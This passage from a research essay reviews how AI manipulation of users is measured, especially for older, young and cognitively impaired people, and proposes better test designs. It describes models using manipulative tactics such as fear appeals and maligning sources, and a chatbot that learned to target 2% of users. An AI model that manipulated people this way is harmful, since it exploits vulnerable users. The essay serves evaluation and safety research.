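| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Counting an AI's manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring their effect. On public policy, the manipulative version used tactics more than three times as often as the other version but changed hardly any more minds. Across three topics and four outcomes, the researchers found a reliable difference between the two versions in only three of twelve comparisons.

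The tactics may still be harmful. If replies were independent, a conversation with five of them would contain at least one tactic about 84% of the time in the manipulative version and 37% of the time in the other. The two AI conditions therefore differed in how much manipulation they contained, and neither was free of it. The measure of efficacy also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive" efficacy. Adding a group that talked to a model arguing for the same side with only accurate evidence would help separate manipulation from fair persuasion.

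Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in people's beliefs and actions, while maligning others and raising doubts about people's sources of information were correlated with larger changes in beliefs. We can't tell from these correlations which tactics work, because the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. The LLM that counted the tactics was also unreliable on hard cases, matching experts on 95% of clear examples but human raters on only 57% of examples chosen to be hard.

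Akbulut and colleagues break down their sample by country and subject but not by age, and they leave the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work. They did find that Indian participants differed reliably from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one population may not hold for another. Even with everyone's age, we might learn little about older people from these experiments. If 8% of participants were 65 or over, there would be about 800 of them, or roughly 30 in each condition of each experiment.

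### Changing opinions and changing actions

A test that measures only opinions could also rank chatbots in the wrong order. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments included 14,779 people. In the second, talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with talking to a model about a neutral topic.

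The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of these strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

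With so few points to compare, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in the first experiment and nearly 0.8 in the second. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation harder to detect. And the comparison is between versions of a chatbot, not between people, so a person whose opinion changes may still be more likely to act. The results are still a good reason to measure actions directly.

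The 2026 experiments that compared adults of different ages measured ratings and stated intentions, which may not match what people do. A 78-year-old could doubt a caller's story and still pay to end an unpleasant conversation, while a 16-year-old could believe it and do nothing. An age difference in opinions might therefore shrink, grow or reverse when researchers measure behavior.

The action should also be one that a deceived person would regret. Someone who already wants to ban nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing a petition to ban them. A test could instead ask participants to hand over part of a payment they have already earned, sometimes for an honest offer and sometimes for a dishonest one. Comparing how often they accept each kind of offer would measure how well they tell the two apart, as well as how readily they comply. It would also help answer whether AI is equally able to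 make people believe true and false things, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as an open question.

### Models that play people of a certain age

Recruiting people is slow, so researchers often have one LLM play the user while another talks to it. *Persuasion at Play* describes PANDORA, a set of experiments that compared simulated users with people. Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025) told three LLMs to play someone young, old, male, female, urban or rural, then had them judge whether claims were true after reading arguments for and against. On a set of online rumours, the "young" agents were more accurate than the "old" ones, and the same was true of the human volunteers. In the version published in 2026, Borah and colleagues report that accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between simulated groups.

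The paper describes LLMs as promising models of demographic groups, but its evidence is thin. Only four people represented each group, and two of those four saw no persuasive arguments. The other two read arguments written by an LLM, while the LLM agents read arguments written by people, so people and agents never did quite the same task. On individual claims, the best model's answers had a correlation of 0.41 with people's answers, and the correlations for the other two models were 0.12 and 0.03. The 2025 version also contradicts itself about age, reporting higher accuracy for the young in one place and for the old in another.

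Borah and colleagues say the results for PANDORA's "old" agents match research in which older people are more susceptible to fake news. But in the 31 experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones. An LLM trained on text that repeats the common belief that older people fall for fake news more easily could produce PANDORA's result whether or not that belief is true. Borah and colleagues warn that their simulation may reinforce stereotypes.

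*From Simulation to Strategy* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of selling, has a similar problem. A small Llama model played customers in conversations with a sales chatbot. A conversation counted as a success if the chatbot's notes recorded that the customer had shown an interest, most often in finding a restaurant. The chatbot succeeded in 46% of conversations with "teens", 61% with adults aged 20 to 45 and 54% with the "elderly". The simulated customers had no money and didn't have to buy anything, which weakens the researchers' suggestion that teenagers were hardest to persuade because they usually have little to spend. The study had no human customers for comparison, so the result shows only how one model plays a teenager.

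A survey makes it possible to check such role-play against real people. For *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) asked three LLMs to answer a loneliness questionnaire as younger or older adults in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. They also asked the models to estimate how each age group had answered. The results for Italy, on a scale from 3 to 9, show how much the method matters:

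| Source of the average loneliness score | Aged 18 to 34 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 5.09 | 4.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra playing one person | 5.33 | 5.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra estimating the group's answers | 4.95 | 4.10 |

Terra's estimates were close to the survey results, but in role-play it portrayed older Italians as lonelier than younger ones, which is the reverse of the truth. Mistral Small 4 made the same error in three countries. DeepSeek V4 Flash got the order right in every country but portrayed both groups as less lonely than they were. Li and colleagues say that the errors fit a stereotype that old people are lonely, but that their study design can't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a company that tests a companion app on simulated 75-year-olds may be testing it on simulated users who are much lonelier than most real 75-year-olds.

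LLM simulations of people can exaggerate the effects of age or miss them. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), extraversion and openness fell more sharply with age among simulated people than among real ones. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) describes a simulated seven-year-old who asked for coffee when tired, and older agents who hardly differed from middle-aged ones. Midlife was largely absent from the LLM-written stories in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), where the median main character was 23 in stories about younger adults and 72 in stories about older adults.

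The most serious problem with testing manipulation on simulated users is that they don't change their minds as far as real people do. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, matched 391 British adults with simulated versions of themselves. Each pair read the same online comments about a topic such as weight-loss drugs. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. Adding details of a person's background and personality did not consistently help. A test with simulated users could therefore get the average about right and still miss the few people who change their minds completely.

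Simulated users are more useful for studying which tactics a model uses than whether those tactics work. Google DeepMind also ran its policy test on simulated users, with instructions that set each user's knowledge and resistance. One kind of user knew little and had "a tendency to accept its advice". Whether such a user gives in reveals almost nothing, because the instructions largely determine the outcome. The tactics Gemini used are more informative, but the simulation overstated how often it uses them with people. Gemini used at least one tactic in 64.5% of replies when told to manipulate and 22.3% when given only a goal, more than twice the rates with people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

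### What companies and the EU look for

Some AI companies now include manipulation in their safety testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers it alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it as one of four areas of severe risk. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the nine experiments as a foundation for how it tests its models.

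Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as a kind of misuse, in which someone uses a highly manipulative model in ways that could lead to large-scale harm. This definition fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that seriously harms a small number of its users without anyone intending it. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which learned to single out 2% of users, is an example of the second kind. The framework also sets lower thresholds for less severe risks, but so far has none for manipulation. Google says its other safety practices cover other risks, so it may still be looking at vulnerable users outside the framework.

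Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The results of a test based on outcomes depend heavily on who takes part. If a chatbot does significant harm only to people with early dementia, a developer who tests it on healthy adults will miss that harm.

### A test that varies only the user's age

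A better test could begin without human participants. The tester would write several hundred requests for advice, for instance about a loan or a new medicine, and make versions of each that differ only in the user's stated age, such as 15, 45 and 80. The model would have the same goal in every version, perhaps to sell an insurance policy. If it appealed to fear more often when the stated age was 80, the difference must be due to either the stated age or chance.

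Another version should include an irrelevant detail, such as the user's home town, in case adding any personal detail changes the model's tactics. The tester should try hints separately from stated ages, because a hint like "My grandson set this up for me" suggests both that the user is old and that they need help with computers. Whoever scores the replies, whether a person or an LLM, should not see the user's age, because the scorer's stereotypes could create a difference in scores between age groups. The tester would therefore also have to remove any mention of the user's age from the replies.

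Such a test costs little to run, so testers can collect enough replies for a precise result. If Gemini used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of replies to 45-year-olds and 12% of replies to 80-year-olds, a tester would need about 1,400 independent replies in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A model could pass this test by refusing to discuss money with anyone over 70. Researchers should therefore include harmless requests as well as risky ones, and count excessive caution as a failure too. An 80-year-old who asks how to give $500 to a granddaughter should get the same useful answer as a 45-year-old. Condescension is harder to score, but older people could say which of two replies they would rather receive, without knowing which one the model wrote for an older user. Researchers shouldn't count a simpler explanation as condescending if the user has said they are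 confused.

### Finding the people an average conceals

The next stage needs human participants, and researchers should choose them by cognitive ability as well as age, since the risk may be concentrated in people whose thinking has begun to decline. They would have to recruit through clinics and community groups as well as online, test everyone's memory and reasoning, and help with the equipment so that participants who struggle with it don't drop out.

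An average can also hide a small group that suffers most of the harm. Suppose one chatbot moves everybody's opinion by 5 points, and another moves 90% of people by 1 point and the other 10% by 41 points. Both have an average effect of 5 points, but the second is much more dangerous, and a test would show this only if it reported the effect on the worst-affected tenth.

Researchers can't simply pick the tenth of participants who moved furthest, because people's ratings vary for many reasons. If changes in rating followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points and the chatbot had no effect, the top tenth would still move by an average of 44 points. Comparing the top tenth of the people who talked to the chatbot with the top tenth of a control group deals with much of this problem. Alternatively, researchers could use half the participants to find which traits predict a large effect,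 then measure the effect on people with those traits in the other half.

The test should also run for weeks. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* argues that short-term changes in attitude are not enough to explain how persuasion by LLMs works. A romance scam, for example, can take months. A chatbot might use no manipulative tactics on the first day and many on the twentieth, once it has a record of what the user responds to. However, long studies lose participants, and the people who leave may be the most confused or distressed. Researchers would have to follow up with those who left and report how they differed from those who stayed.

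### How many people the test needs

A study large enough to measure a chatbot's average effect can be far too small to compare age groups. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (σ) of 25. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of people needed in each of two groups, one that talks to the chatbot and one that doesn't, is:

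n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. To detect an effect of 10 points, n must be 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 100, or about 100 people in each group.

Now suppose the chatbot moves younger people by 10 points and older people by 13. To detect that 3-point difference, the researchers need four groups, because each age group must have its own control group. The comparison combines the random error of four averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

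n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Detecting a 3-point difference (δ) between the age groups would take about 2,200 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 9,000 in all. Detecting a 10-point difference would still take about 200 people in each of the four. The largest of the four 2026 experiments that compared age groups had 616 participants in total, so all four could easily have missed small differences.

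Adjusting for people's starting opinions would reduce the number of people needed. If starting and final opinions had a correlation of 0.7, about 1,100 people per group would be enough to detect the 3-point difference.

Recruiting the right people would help much more. The older group could move 3 points further on average because one older person in ten moves 30 points further and the rest are no different from the young. If researchers could identify those people beforehand and compare them with younger adults, they would need only about 22 in each group. That calculation assumes that everyone's opinions vary equally, and no existing test identifies such people perfectly. Even so, a few dozen carefully chosen participants could reveal more about vulnerability than thousands from a crowd-working site.

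### Testing on children and people with impaired judgement

Researchers could most easily harm the people they most need to study. But if they leave these people out, nobody learns what is safe for them, as Rogers and colleagues point out about medical research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that ethical concerns make realistic tests of manipulation difficult even with ordinary adults.

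Consent is harder to get when an experiment depends on hiding the chatbot's goal. A parent can give permission and a 13-year-old can agree, but the researchers can't tell the teenager exactly what the chatbot will try to do. An adult with mild dementia may understand a study about choosing between two gifts but not one in which a friendly chatbot is secretly working against them.

Explaining the manipulation to participants afterwards may not undo its effect. Google DeepMind showed its participants a video and made them pass a quiz about what had happened. Someone with a poor memory might pass the quiz, forget the explanation by the following week and still believe what the chatbot said. Researchers who include such people should check on them later and involve someone they trust.

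Researchers can also reduce the risk by measuring susceptibility with choices that have harmless outcomes. A chatbot could try to persuade a child to choose a red sticker over an equally good blue one, or an older adult to choose one of two gift cards of the same value. Such tests might underestimate how well people defend themselves when more is at stake, since few people would bother to resist advice about a choice that hardly matters.

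Some people could agree in advance to surprise tests. For example, an older adult could agree, while still in good health, to receive practice scams at unannounced times over the next two years and name a relative the researchers may contact. Each practice scam would end at the first click with an explanation, as Heiding and Lermen's phishing emails did. Participants should be able to leave at any time, and the researchers should treat signs of distress as a request to leave.

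Simulated users can replace people in some of the riskiest tests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) proposes safety testing with simulated children, so that no real child has to face adversarial prompts. The paper compares the agents' language with that of real children and has experts assess the agents. An agent that speaks like a six-year-old may not trust like one, so these agents can't show how many children would believe a chatbot. They could still reveal dangerous replies that a developer should fix before any child takes part.

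For vulnerable people, the safest experiment would probably vary the protection instead of the manipulation. Everyone would use the kind of chatbot they already use, and a random half would also get a new safeguard, such as a warning about requests for money, so no participant would face more manipulation than in daily life. If the safeguard worked, the researchers could give it to everyone, but they wouldn't know how manipulative the chatbot had been without it.
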